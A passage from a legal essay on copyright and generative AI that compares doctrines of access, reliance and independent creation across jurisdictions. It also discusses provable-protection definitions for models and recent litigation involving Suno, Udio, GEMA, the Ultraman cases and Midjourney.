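Courts differ on how far that last rule goes. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), an amateur Chicago-area songwriter persuaded a jury that the Bee Gees had taken "How Deep Is Your Love" from his song. The songwriter had performed it two or three times locally and sent it to eleven music companies. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that this was too little to show access and that the similarity between the songs could not make up for the missing evidence. The Bee Gees also had a tape of themselves working the song out in a French studio.

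### Copying without knowing it

George Harrison had no such tape when the owner of "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons, sued him over "My Sweet Lord". According to *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), the Chiffons' song consists essentially of a three-note phrase sung four times, then a five-note phrase sung four times. Harrison's song has the first phrase four times and the second three times, then a passage about as long as the second phrase. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert had never come across that sequence elsewhere. Both songs also had the same ornamental note in the same place.

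Access was easy to show. "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States for five weeks and a hit in England for seven, and Harrison knew it. Judge Richard Owen questioned him at length about how he wrote his song. Harrison described playing two chords backstage in Copenhagen while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna", but he could not say when the crucial notes had appeared, or whether he or the keyboard player Billy Preston had come up with them.

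Owen held that Harrison had infringed, although he believed that Harrison had not copied deliberately. He concluded that the combination of notes pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember.

A commentary from George Washington University's law school doubts that Owen asked the right questions. It disputes his finding that the harmonies were identical, and points out that Harrison could not read music and had not written the score used for the comparison. More generally, an honest composer cannot easily disprove a subconscious memory, so after *Bright Tunes* anyone accused of copying a famous song has little chance of showing independent creation if the two songs are close.

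Japan's Supreme Court took a case with some of the same features two years later. The owner of "The Boulevard of Broken Dreams", an American song from the 1930s, sued over "One Rainy Night in Tokyo", which a Japanese television executive wrote in 1963. The Court held that even an identical work is not a copy unless its maker based it on the earlier one, according to the English translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Japanese lawyers call this requirement reliance. A composer who did not know of a song and had no opportunity to encounter it is not liable, even if he was careless in not knowing.

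The executive worked for a broadcaster with an enormous record collection and had once worked temporarily handling the records, but the Court found this insufficient. Only some music experts and enthusiasts in Japan knew the American song in 1963, the shared melody was of a type common in popular music, and the Japanese song contained a melody that the American song lacked.

It is less clear how a Japanese court would treat Harrison, who had certainly heard the earlier song. Ueno writes in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that a court may find no reliance where a person once knew a work but has completely forgotten it. Japanese scholars have not settled the point. Takano's *依拠性について* ("On Reliance", 2022) has a section on the problems with accepting unconscious reliance.

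### Access through a model

A user may not know of a work that the model was trained on. If only the user's knowledge counted, people could avoid liability by having a model do the copying. But users could be liable for output that resembles any of millions of works they had never heard of if the model's training always counted too.

Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, recounts how a Japanese government committee discussed in 2016 and 2017 whether AI output relies on the works used in training. One view was that including a work in the training data is access, so a court need only ask whether the output is similar to the work. Another was that training breaks a work into parameters and that a model which retains only fragments or abstractions is using ideas, so there would be reliance only where the model had kept the work's expression. Critics of the first view added that if access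 alone were enough, independent creation would hardly be available as a defence for anyone using AI.

In its 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs mostly infers reliance on an earlier work from access to it. Suppose a user generates an image that resembles an illustrator's picture of a child rowing through a flooded city. If the user knew the picture and fed it into the model or typed its title, the user relied on it. If the user did not know the picture and asked only for a child rowing through a flooded city, the result depends on the training data. If the picture was in the data, the agency presumes reliance because there was objectively access to it. If it was not, the resemblance is a coincidence and does not infringe.

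The user can rebut the presumption by showing that technical measures keep the expression of training works out of the model's output. The guidance mentions filters, and systems whose design gives good reason to think such output will not occur. It is hard to see when this exception would apply, because nobody sues until a similar output has appeared, which suggests that the safeguard failed. The guidance also records an opinion that safeguards should clear the user only of negligence, not of reliance. Ueno thinks the circumstances in which the exception would apply need more study.

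The illustrator may not know what was in the training data. According to a teaching handout by AXIES, a Japanese association of universities, she can still establish reliance by showing that the user had access to her picture or that the output is highly similar to it. The user can answer with evidence that the picture was not in the training data.

Even when reliance is found, an unwitting user does not face every remedy. A Japanese court can order any infringer to stop, but damages require intent or negligence, and criminal penalties require intent. Under the guidance, an innocent user might still have to pay the equivalent of a reasonable licence fee. All of this is an official reading of existing law, which courts are free to reject.

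That reading suits models better than *Bright Tunes* does, because a developer can in principle check whether a file was in a training set, whereas Owen had to infer a memory that nobody could inspect. The difficulty is getting the developer to disclose this. Japanese courts can order parties to produce documents, and the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* asks AI companies to tell people who are suing, or preparing to sue, whether particular web addresses were in their training data. But the code is voluntary, and a company may decline if it explains why. It covers only information the company can easily check, and an artist generally cannot use it to ask whether her picture was collected from some other address.

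### Who has to prove what

American courts have not adopted a special presumption for AI like Japan's. In Cohen's view, a defendant whose output resembles a work in the training data had access to that work through the model. That seems right, and it leaves the parties to argue about similarity. American claimants also have an advantage in proving what the training data contained, because they can demand many of the other side's documents before trial.

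In the EU, proof that the defendant drew on the earlier work depends largely on national law. In France, once a claimant has shown that a later work reproduces the original features of an earlier one, the defendant must show that the resemblance came from chance or from something like a shared source of inspiration. German courts leave the burden with the claimant but treat extensive similarity as prima facie evidence of copying, which the defendant can counter with facts that make coincidence a serious possibility. Unconscious borrowing also infringes in Germany. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which helps identify large sources but will seldom show whether a particular picture was used.

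Australian law requires both resemblance to the earlier work and actual use of it, as the High Court said in *S.W. Hart v Edwards Hot Water Systems* (1985). The claimant must prove this causal link, which a judge may infer from similarity and opportunity to copy. Australian courts draw on *Francis Day & Hunter v Bron* (1963), in which the English Court of Appeal accepted that a composer could copy unconsciously but refused to infer copying from similar opening bars alone. In *Elwood*, the court did not have to infer copying because Cotton On had openly used the earlier shirt.

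Chinese judges commonly describe their test as access plus substantial similarity, and a possibility of access is enough. In Qiong Yao's case, the court inferred access from the broadcast of the series based on her script. The Guangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly in a 2024 case about Ultraman images. The character was famous and widely available online, and the operator of the AI service offered no contrary evidence, so the court did not need to examine a training set.

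Fame therefore makes copying easier to prove in all these systems. The owners of Ultraman and "He's So Fine" could rely on their works' fame, while a little-known illustrator will often need the training records or a very close match.

### Near access-freeness

Some computer scientists have tried to build the absence of copying into the model itself. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based their definition on access and substantial similarity. They compare a model p, which may have trained on a work C, with a model q that never had access to C. Write p(y|x) for the probability that p produces the output y when a user enters the prompt x. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, prompt and output,

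p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × q(y|x).

If k is small, training on C cannot have made any output much more likely. Because the limit applies to each output, it also applies to the total probability of producing anything substantially similar to C. Suppose q would produce such an output with probability 2^-40, about one in a trillion. If k is 10, p can be at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to do so, which limits the probability to 2^-30, about one in a billion. If k were 40, the bound would be 1 and would give no protection.

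The paper also gives a way to make such models. The developer splits the training data into two parts, so that C is in only one of them, and trains a model on each. For every possible output, the developer takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to one. A model that has memorised C may give it a probability of 0.9, but the developer uses the other model's 2^-40 before scaling. The less the two models agree, the larger the scaling factor. If the smaller probabilities add up to only 1/1,024, the developer multiplies each by 1,024, which gives the k of 10 in the example.

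Cohen proved that this can fail badly. A training method could also store each work in a table under a description of its ideas. If a user then types the ideas of C, which copyright does not protect, the model trained on C gives C a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of 0. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities eliminates every output except C, to which the other model gives a probability of 2^-40, and scaling raises that to 1. The definition is still formally met, but k has risen to 40 for this prompt. Cohen gives the example of a model that returns the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* to someone who asks for rhyming advice about life.

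Setting a low k for each prompt does not solve the problem, because users can enter many prompts. With k at 10, a model may reveal ten bits of a stored file in each answer. A model that produced ten random bits would get them all right with probability 2^-10, so a model that always gets them right is 2^10 times as likely to produce them, which is the most that k = 10 allows. Cohen proved that a user can reconstruct the entire training set this way, and that a smaller k only increases the number of prompts needed.

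These models are contrived for the proofs, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may offer useful protection in ordinary settings. But Cohen also describes an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that gives some evidence of weakness outside the proofs. It tested image models protected by a variant of the method. Prompting with a target picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised the success rate to 13.64%. Specially written prompts raised these rates to 8.52% and 77.36%.

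### A clean room for users

Cohen's alternative is based on how software companies write programs compatible with a competitor's. One team describes what the competitor's program does, and another team, which has never seen its code, writes a new program from the description. Any remaining similarity then results from independent creation.

For a generative model, the clean room is a hypothetical setting in which a user, with all their prompts, edits and outside knowledge, works with a model trained on the same data minus a protected work C and everything derived from C. The user is blameless if, for every C, the probability that they would produce something substantially similar to C in that setting is at most a small number β. The training method offers clean-room protection if every blameless user's probability of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ. This definition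 covers long conversations as well as single prompts, and under mild assumptions it excludes models like the one with the table.

Cohen proved that a developer can provide this protection through differential privacy, a method of training with added randomness that limits the effect of any one item on the result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The proof also requires that no more than one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work. Leaving aside a small extra term that some versions of the method need, the guarantee is

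κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β,

where N is the number of copyrighted works from which the training data derives.

With ε at 5 and N at 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of between one in a million and one in a billion. The guarantee limits the risk of copying to 3% if β is one in a billion, but is worthless if β is one in a million. Cohen suggests in an example that one in a million would be enough for someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk, but the formula requires about three in a billion.

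The data requirement is also hard to meet. Copies, parodies and excerpts of the same work are all over the internet, and Cohen calls it hopeless to remove them from a dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. Cleaning tens of thousands of items, enough to adapt an existing model, might be feasible at some expense. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

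Vyas and colleagues overstated what their definition does when they wrote that it reduces determining infringement to choosing an acceptable k and a suitable model q. Both definitions rely on the law to supply the set of works substantially similar to C, and neither determines whether a particular picture belongs in it. A judge comparing the third and fourth flooded streets would still have to decide which details were expression. A low probability also would not help a defendant much once a similar output had appeared, because the court would be judging that output and the model had trained on C.

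Near access-freeness also permits most imitation of style. If the illustrator has 200 pictures in the training data, a model trained without the flooded street can still learn her red outlines and tiny hands from the other 199. It may produce the football match almost as readily as a model trained on all 200.

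## Sound recordings, sound-alikes and pastiche

A band that studies a hit record and imitates its sound as exactly as it can has copied deliberately, so it could not plead independent creation. In the United States it does not need that defence if it plays and sings every note itself, because a claim by the record's owner fails under the same sound-alike rule that defeated Lehrman and Sage's claim over Genny's output.

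A sound-alike band that records a song without a licence can infringe the song's copyright even if it doesn't infringe the copyright in the recording it imitates. The song has its own copyright, as does the script of a recorded reading. Songwriters and music publishers generally own the song, meaning the melody, harmony and words, while a record company generally owns the recording. American law makes songs fairly easy to license. Once a song has been released on record with permission, anyone can record their own version for a fee set by a federal board, as long as they keep the basic melody and character.

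### Why Congress allowed imitation

Federal copyright did not cover recordings until the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 92-140* (1971). Udio, an AI music company that record companies have sued, recounts the law's history in its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024). It says the record industry wanted to stop people from copying and selling records, but many in the industry feared lawsuits over any new record in the same general style as an old one. Congress therefore protected the recorded sounds and left imitation free. A commentator wrote at the time that this spared judges from comparing the "styles, arrangements and tones" of different performers. Udio has an interest in this account, but the text of the 1971 law supports it.

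The rule is now in section 114(b) of the Copyright Act (17 USC 114, *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*). The right to reproduce a recording covers only copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording". The right to adapt it covers only new versions made from those sounds, such as remixes. Neither right extends to a recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original.

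Fixing a sound means storing it in a lasting form, such as a tape or a file. The fixation is independent if the sounds come from a new source, for example a different singer at a microphone. "Independent" means something narrower here than in independent creation, because the singer may know the original by heart and play it between takes. Taylor Swift relied on this rule when she re-recorded her early albums after another company had acquired the originals. Udio pointed out that photographers don't have this freedom, because a new photograph can infringe simply by looking too much like an old one.

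### Very short samples

American appeals courts disagree about the word "entirely". In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), a film's soundtrack included an N.W.A. rap track that used a two-second guitar chord from a Funkadelic record, lowered in pitch and looped. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati reasoned that a recording containing any of the original's sounds does not consist entirely of other sounds, so the owner can object to even the smallest sample. "Get a license or do not sample," the judges wrote. They did not think this would stifle much creativity, since a musician who likes a riff can recreate it in the studio.

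The appeals court in San Francisco rejected that reasoning in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), which concerned a 0.23-second burst of horns in Madonna's "Vogue". The majority assumed for the sake of argument that her producer had lifted it from an older disco track. It reasoned that the sentence about imitation limits owners' rights and does not address recordings that mix new sounds with a few old ones. It therefore applied the ordinary rule that copying does not infringe if it is so trivial that an average audience would not recognise it.

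*VMG Salsoul* is better reasoned, because the rule that wholly new recordings never infringe does not imply that all partly new ones do. But *Bridgeport* still binds federal courts in Nashville, while *VMG Salsoul* binds those in Los Angeles. Neither binds the courts in Boston and New York, where the main AI music cases are.

### The suits against Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio each offer a model that turns a short description, with or without the user's own lyrics, into a finished track. The major record companies sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York in June 2024. Suno and Udio answered that their models had learned from very many recordings, presumably including the labels' own.

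Udio argued that its model computes new sounds from what it has learned about musical styles, and does not store recordings or stitch samples together. It said its tracks are therefore lawful under section 114(b), even when they imitate a record. Udio also used this point to defend its training, arguing that copying works behind the scenes has always been fair use when the resulting product does not infringe.

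The labels have mostly avoided a fight over the first part of that argument. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) against Suno does not currently allege that the model's outputs infringe, unless the evidence shows that they "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of the recordings, wording that comes from section 114(b). The labels mainly claim that Suno infringed as soon as it copied their recordings for training. Section 114(b) does not protect Suno from this claim, because a downloaded file contains the recording's actual sounds. Whether fair use excuses the download is a separate question. In a newer complaint against Udio, Sony Music (2026) argues that the outputs serve the same purpose as its recordings and replace them, which would weigh against fair use even if each output were lawful by itself.

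The labels do use outputs as evidence of what Suno copied. They gave Suno's model the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, and collected 29 tracks that resembled the original. One had the distinctive rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". Udio had already objected to a similar test with Frank Sinatra's "My Way", arguing that a model could have learned the tune from any of the hundreds of recordings on Spotify, and that the tune belongs to two music publishers who are not suing. This is a good objection, because most of the similarities the labels describe are in melody and rhythm. Berry's publisher would have a much easier claim over the 29 tracks than his record company would.

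### Does a model make an independent fixation?

In a different case, Tony Justice and other independent musicians sued Suno over its outputs as well as its training. The most direct argument that nothing Suno's model produces can infringe a recording is in the company's brief asking the court to dismiss the output claim. Suno (2025) argued that a track could infringe the rights in a recording only if it contained a sample of that recording, "in the manner of a collage". Its model generates only new sounds, so on this view even an output that sounded identical to a record would be lawful.

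For ordinary outputs, Suno is probably right. A model that has learned from thousands of country records and produces an unfamiliar country song is in much the same position as a session musician who grew up listening to them. The new file contains no sound copied from any record.

The argument is weaker if the model has memorised a recording. Section 114(b) covers sounds recaptured "indirectly", and nobody would call an MP3 of a record an independent fixation, even though encoding discards much of the original signal and the player has to reconstruct the rest. If a model regenerated a particular performance, with the singer's breaths and the drummer's hesitations in the same places, it would be hard to describe the result as "other sounds" merely because the model had computed them from parameters. The labels would have to show that this happened, and a similar melody would not be enough,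 because a cover version has that too.

Courts have not yet had to decide this question. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, Oetken left open how the law treats a perfect copy. After Justice and the other musicians amended their complaint, Suno (2025) moved to dismiss the new version, dropping its argument about sampling and objecting that the musicians had not identified a single infringing track. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, let the output claim proceed anyway. The complaint listed about 100 outputs that resembled or replicated other people's music, and he thought it plausible that the model had done the same to the plaintiffs' songs. He did not discuss section 114(b). Because the plaintiffs own rights in both songs and recordings, they could win on the songs even if they lose on the recordings.

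Justice had less success against Udio. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York dismissed the parallel output claim in May 2026 because it lacked specific allegations, but gave Justice 30 days to add some.

### Settlements and new claims

Two of the three major record groups have settled with Udio, and Wieduwilt describes Sony as the last one still suing it. Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025. AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA v. Suno* reports that Suno promised a licensed model in which artists choose whether to make their voices and likenesses available. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over some of the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

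Suno released the new models, called v6, in September. It told Axios that it had built them from the ground up and trained them on licensed Warner music and its own users' data, drawing on lessons from its earlier models (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* quotes the company's assurance that the data included nothing from Universal or Sony. Universal and Sony call v6 a roundabout way of training on unlicensed music, Campbell reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

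Section 114(b) may matter more in that dispute than in the original one. If the users' data includes tracks that people made with the older models, Suno can argue that copying an imitation of a record does not recapture the record's sounds. The argument would not apply to the copying Suno did to train the older models, or to any melodies carried over from one model to the next.

The labels also make a claim that does not depend on how the outputs sound. YouTube hides the address of each media file behind a "rolling cipher", a code that changes from time to time, and the labels say Suno and Udio used software to get around it. Section 1201(a) of the Copyright Act forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work. Suno replies that anyone can watch YouTube, so the cipher controls only copying, and that Congress, to preserve fair use, left people free to bypass copying controls. In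 April 2026, Hellerstein let Sony's version of the claim against Udio continue (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026). In August, Saylor let the labels' claim against Suno continue, but said he would need evidence about how the cipher works before deciding whether Suno broke the law.

The number of recordings at stake has also grown from the 560 listed in the first suit against Suno. After seeing Suno's training data, Universal and Sony tried to add about 61,000 more. Saylor refused and suggested a separate case, which they filed on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Sony has filed a similar second suit against Udio over more than 30,000 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. In its answer to the September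 suit, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with a downloading tool and pleaded fair use. On 30 October it asked Saylor to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the first one. The motions that could decide the first case are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year.

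### The songs in Munich

In Germany, song owners have already won against Suno. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and publishers, sued over six works, including "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that the case concerned melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement. The lyrics were not in dispute because GEMA had supplied them in its prompts, along with each song's title and a musical style. The prompts gave no instructions about the tune.

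The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 31 July 2026. The judges refused to appoint an expert and compared the music themselves, listening for whether the original remained recognisable. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they did not think replacing a major sixth with a minor sixth was enough to break the connection. It took 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and only four for the easiest song. Because one song had taken so many prompts, the court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available whenever a user wanted them, but it held that Suno had communicated them to the public in another way.

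Suno can appeal, but the case shows that defeating the record companies on section 114(b) would settle little. A model that sang "Rasputin" in a wholly new voice, with no sound from the 1978 record, could still infringe copyright in the song.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

The European Union gives record producers a related right to control copies of their recordings "in whole or in part". A long dispute over one drum pattern has determined what counts as a part. In 1997 the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas made "Nur mir" for the rapper Sabrina Setlur. The track loops a two-second rhythm sequence copied electronically from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (De Vroey and Verbaenen, 2026, *Pelham II*).

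Everyone accepted that Pelham could have imitated Kraftwerk's sequence instead of sampling it. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held this against him, reasoning that he had no need to take the recording because a competent producer could have recreated the sequence in a studio. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that ruling in 2016, partly because making musicians recreate every sample would restrict hip-hop, where the sample itself is part of the art.

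The case then went to the EU's Court of Justice, which held in *Pelham I* (2019) that even a very short sample is a partial reproduction, which the producer can prevent. But a musician who alters a sample until it is unrecognisable to the ear has not reproduced the recording, because the producer's right has to leave room for artistic freedom. The German court later found that Kraftwerk's rhythm was still recognisable in "Nur mir".

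*Pelham I* is stricter than *VMG Salsoul* on recognisable samples, since the EU judges did not ask whether two seconds were a substantial amount. It is more lenient than *Bridgeport* on unrecognisable samples. A sound-alike contains no sample, so it should be outside the producer's right, although the EU has no provision as explicit as section 114(b).

### Pastiche and open imitation

An EU directive lets member states permit copying for caricature, parody or pastiche, but does not define pastiche. Germany adopted the exception in 2021, which gave Pelham a new defence for later uses of the track. The Federal Court of Justice therefore asked the EU court what pastiche means and whether the artist must have intended it.

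The Court answered on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II* (C-590/23), reproduced in IPPT's *CJEU* (2026). It held that pastiche covers creations that evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them, rather than creative reuse in general. The new creation must also use some of those works' characteristic elements to engage with them in an "artistic or creative dialogue" that people can recognise as such. The dialogue can be an "overt stylistic imitation", a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement, and musicians can use sampling to engage in it.

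The pastiche must be recognisable to someone who is familiar with the existing work and has the necessary intellectual understanding. A tribute to an obscure record can therefore qualify even if most listeners miss the reference. The artist's private intention does not matter. Rosati, in *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), suggests that the "person familiar" may become another of the law's hypothetical people, like the average consumer, and may help explain the recognisability test in *Mio and konektra*.

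*Pelham II* gives some support to Rosati's earlier argument that imitating a style can infringe, because otherwise nobody would need an exception for it. But a musician needs the pastiche exception only after taking something protected. Someone who writes a new electronic piece in Kraftwerk's manner, with new melodies and no samples, has probably taken nothing protected and so need not show any dialogue with Kraftwerk. A musician who also borrows a recognisable melody or a two-second loop now has a defence if the imitation is open and the result is clearly different.

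The word "overt" narrows the exception. Jones Day's *Music Sampling and Pastiche* (2026) stresses that concealed imitation and plagiarism are not covered, and Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* warns that the ruling's conditions may significantly limit its practical effect. A producer who borrows a recognisable loop to avoid hiring a drummer, and gives listeners no sense that the new track responds to the old one, would fail the test.

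Many AI tracks would also fail the pastiche test. If a user asked for background music and the model returned a recognisable piece of "Metall auf Metall" in an otherwise unrelated tune, a listener who knows Kraftwerk would notice the resemblance but might hear no dialogue with the original. The user's ignorance of the borrowing would not rule out pastiche, because the test is objective, but that ignorance would not create the required dialogue. The case for pastiche would be much better if the same user asked for an electronic lament about a broken dishwasher, with Kraftwerk's rhythm and deadpan delivery. The German court was left to apply the test to "Nur mir".

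### Producers and performers

Performers have rights of their own, which are also tied to particular performances. In the EU, a singer can control recordings of her performance and copies of those recordings. In the United States, a performer is often an author of the recording but signs the copyright over to a label. A separate provision forbids recording live music without the musicians' consent. These rights give a singer a claim if a developer copies her recordings without permission or a legal exception. They do not cover a new performance by someone who sings like her, which is why several musicians, including Jason Isbell, have brought a separate suit against Suno based on their identities.

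Australia's Copyright Act 1968 gives the owner of a sound recording the right to make a copy of it, and the Federal Court held in *CBS Records v Telmak* (1987) that a sound-alike record is not a copy. Since 2005 performers have shared ownership of recordings of their live performances with the producer, unless someone commissioned the recording or the parties agreed otherwise. A sound-alike can still infringe copyright in the song. In 2011 the Full Federal Court held that the flute riff in Men at Work's "Down Under" infringed "Kookaburra Sits in the Old Gum Tree", a children's round, although the band played every note itself. Australia allows fair dealing for parody or satire but not for pastiche, so a sincere tribute that used a protected melody would have no obvious defence.

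China's Copyright Law gives producers control over copying, distributing and renting out their recordings and putting them online. Performers can also object to distortion of their image in a performance. Both rights apply to an existing recording or performance, so a sound-alike should infringe neither. A producer may record a new version of a lawfully recorded song without permission if they pay for it, unless the song's owner has declared that others may not use it. Parody and pastiche do not appear in the list of permitted uses.

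Japan's Copyright Act gives the right to reproduce a recording to its producer, the person who first fixed the sounds. A performer has the right to record her own performance and can object to changes that harm her reputation. A new singer's imitation reproduces neither the old recording nor the old performance, but it could infringe copyright in the song under the test in *Esashi Oiwake* if the melody is recognisable and the imitation's maker relied on the original. Japan has no exception for parody or pastiche.

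The Australian, Chinese and Japanese statutes are less clear about short samples than about imitation. In Australia, an owner must show that the defendant copied a substantial part of the recording, so a fraction of a second of horns may well not need a licence. The Chinese and Japanese statutes set no minimum length for a sample and have no equivalent of the EU's rule about altered sounds. A musician in Tokyo or Beijing who wants to use two seconds of a Kraftwerk track would be safer performing the passage than sampling it, with a licence for the song if the passage is original enough to need one.

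## Copied characters and who is responsible for outputs

A musician can avoid infringing the rights in a record by playing everything again from scratch, but a new drawing of Bugs Bunny can infringe even if the artist traced nothing and the pose, setting and costume are all new. Image and video generators easily produce such pictures. Chinese courts were among the first to rule on them, and Hollywood studios have since sued over them in California.

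### Characters as expression

The leading modern American case on copied characters is *DC Comics v. Towle*. Mark Towle sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, as it looked in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, for about $90,000 each. Ikuta (2015), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Batmobile was a character, that DC Comics owned the copyright in it, and that the replicas infringed.

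Loeb & Loeb's *DC Comics v. Towle dba Garage Gotham* (2015) gives the court's test for whether copyright protects a character. The character generally needs both physical and conceptual qualities, must be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and must be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. Towle objected that the Batmobile's appearance had changed over the years. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Holy Copyrightability, Batman* (2015), the court thought enough had stayed the same: the bat wings and emblems, the up-to-date weapons, and the car's role as Batman's loyal sidekick.

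Many characters fail this test. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect Eleanor, the name of a series of Ford Mustangs in four car-chase films, because the cars had no personality and no consistent look. The quarrelling fathers in *Nichols* were stock types, and Learned Hand warned that the less an author develops a character, the less copyright can protect it. For the same reason, an AI-generated picture of "a wizard" usually won't infringe copyright.

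Once a character qualifies for copyright protection, the owner can object to new pictures of it under the right to reproduce the work or the right to adapt it, which American law calls the right to prepare derivative works. The court compares the new picture with the features that make the character recognisable, so the owner does not have to find a matching frame.

The other systems reach similar results. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1997, in a case about Popeye neckties, that a character is an abstract idea and not a work. But it held that a picture can infringe if it has the features by which people recognise the character in the original drawings, even if it matches no single panel. Australia has no adaptation right for artistic works, so owners there rely on the reproduction right, which covers making a solid object from a flat drawing. EU law has not harmonised the adaptation right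 in general, so national law decides whether an altered character is an adaptation or a partial reproduction.

A recognisable imitation of a character does not always infringe copyright. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2013 that copyright could protect Pippi Longstocking as a character, but ruled against the rights owner in a dispute over a supermarket's advertisements for carnival costumes. Although the models were clearly meant to be Pippi, the supermarket had taken only a few outward features, such as the red plaits, of a character whom Astrid Lindgren had created mainly in words.

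### Ultraman in Guangzhou and Hangzhou

Ultraman is a silver and red giant who has fought monsters on Japanese television since 1966. The company that holds the Chinese licence for the character sued two AI services and won both cases.

The defendant in Guangzhou ran a website that sold memberships with an AI drawing feature. When a member typed a prompt, the website sent it to another company's image model and returned the picture. The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024 that the website's operator had itself infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt Ultraman. Some pictures showed him much as he appears on television, while others combined his features with new ones.

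The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded 10,000, about $1,400. It also ordered the operator to take technical measures, such as keyword filters, to stop ordinary prompts about Ultraman from producing pictures substantially similar to him. The operator had already blocked some words by then, but typing the name of one Ultraman, Tiga, still produced such pictures. DLA Piper notes that the court held the operator liable despite its filters because they were not fully effective. The court refused the licensee's request to order the deletion of Ultraman material from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

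To decide whether the operator was at fault, the court looked to China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, which require providers to respect intellectual property. It found that the operator should have given rights owners a way to complain, warned users not to infringe, and labelled its pictures as AI-generated. A small company that rents its model from someone else could carry out these modest duties.

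In the Hangzhou case, the platform offered general image models and let users upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small file of adjustments that makes a general model good at drawing one subject. Users trained LoRAs on Ultraman and published them on the platform, where anyone could use them to generate new pictures. The Hangzhou Internet Court ordered the platform to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, and the city's Intermediate Court upheld the decision in December 2024.

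DLA Piper describes the Hangzhou courts as reaching the same conclusion as the Guangzhou court, but for different reasons. The Hangzhou courts held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, not for infringing directly. How much care the platform had to take depended on the type of service, how it earned money, how famous the work was and what precautions were available. This platform made money from its users' activity and displayed Ultraman models where its staff would almost certainly have seen them. A platform that hosted a LoRA of an obscure webcomic character, and removed it when the artist complained, would have a much better defence.

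### The Hollywood suits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator, in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued in September over characters including Superman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo, and the court later consolidated the cases. In their complaint, Disney and Universal called Midjourney's service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies, Rosati reports. The studios object both to Midjourney using their characters in training and to it supplying subscribers with pictures of those characters, according to a post on Tushnet's blog, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

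The complaint set Midjourney's pictures beside the studios' own. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025) reproduces one comparison, in which Midjourney's Yoda holds a blue lightsaber and the Yoda in *Star Wars* holds a green one. The change of colour does little to help Midjourney, because the face, ears and robe identify the character as Yoda.

Midjourney says its training was fair use. On outputs, it says that its terms forbid users to infringe and that it cannot know which users are infringing, because people can have legitimate reasons to draw characters from popular culture. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that Midjourney also blamed the studios for not using the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), under which they could have listed the addresses of specific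 pictures. The argument about legitimate reasons has some force, because a parody or a private sketch may well be fair use. The takedown argument is weaker. Removing one picture of Yoda does not stop the model from drawing another. Congress also wrote the procedure for hosts of material stored by users, whereas Midjourney's own model makes these pictures.

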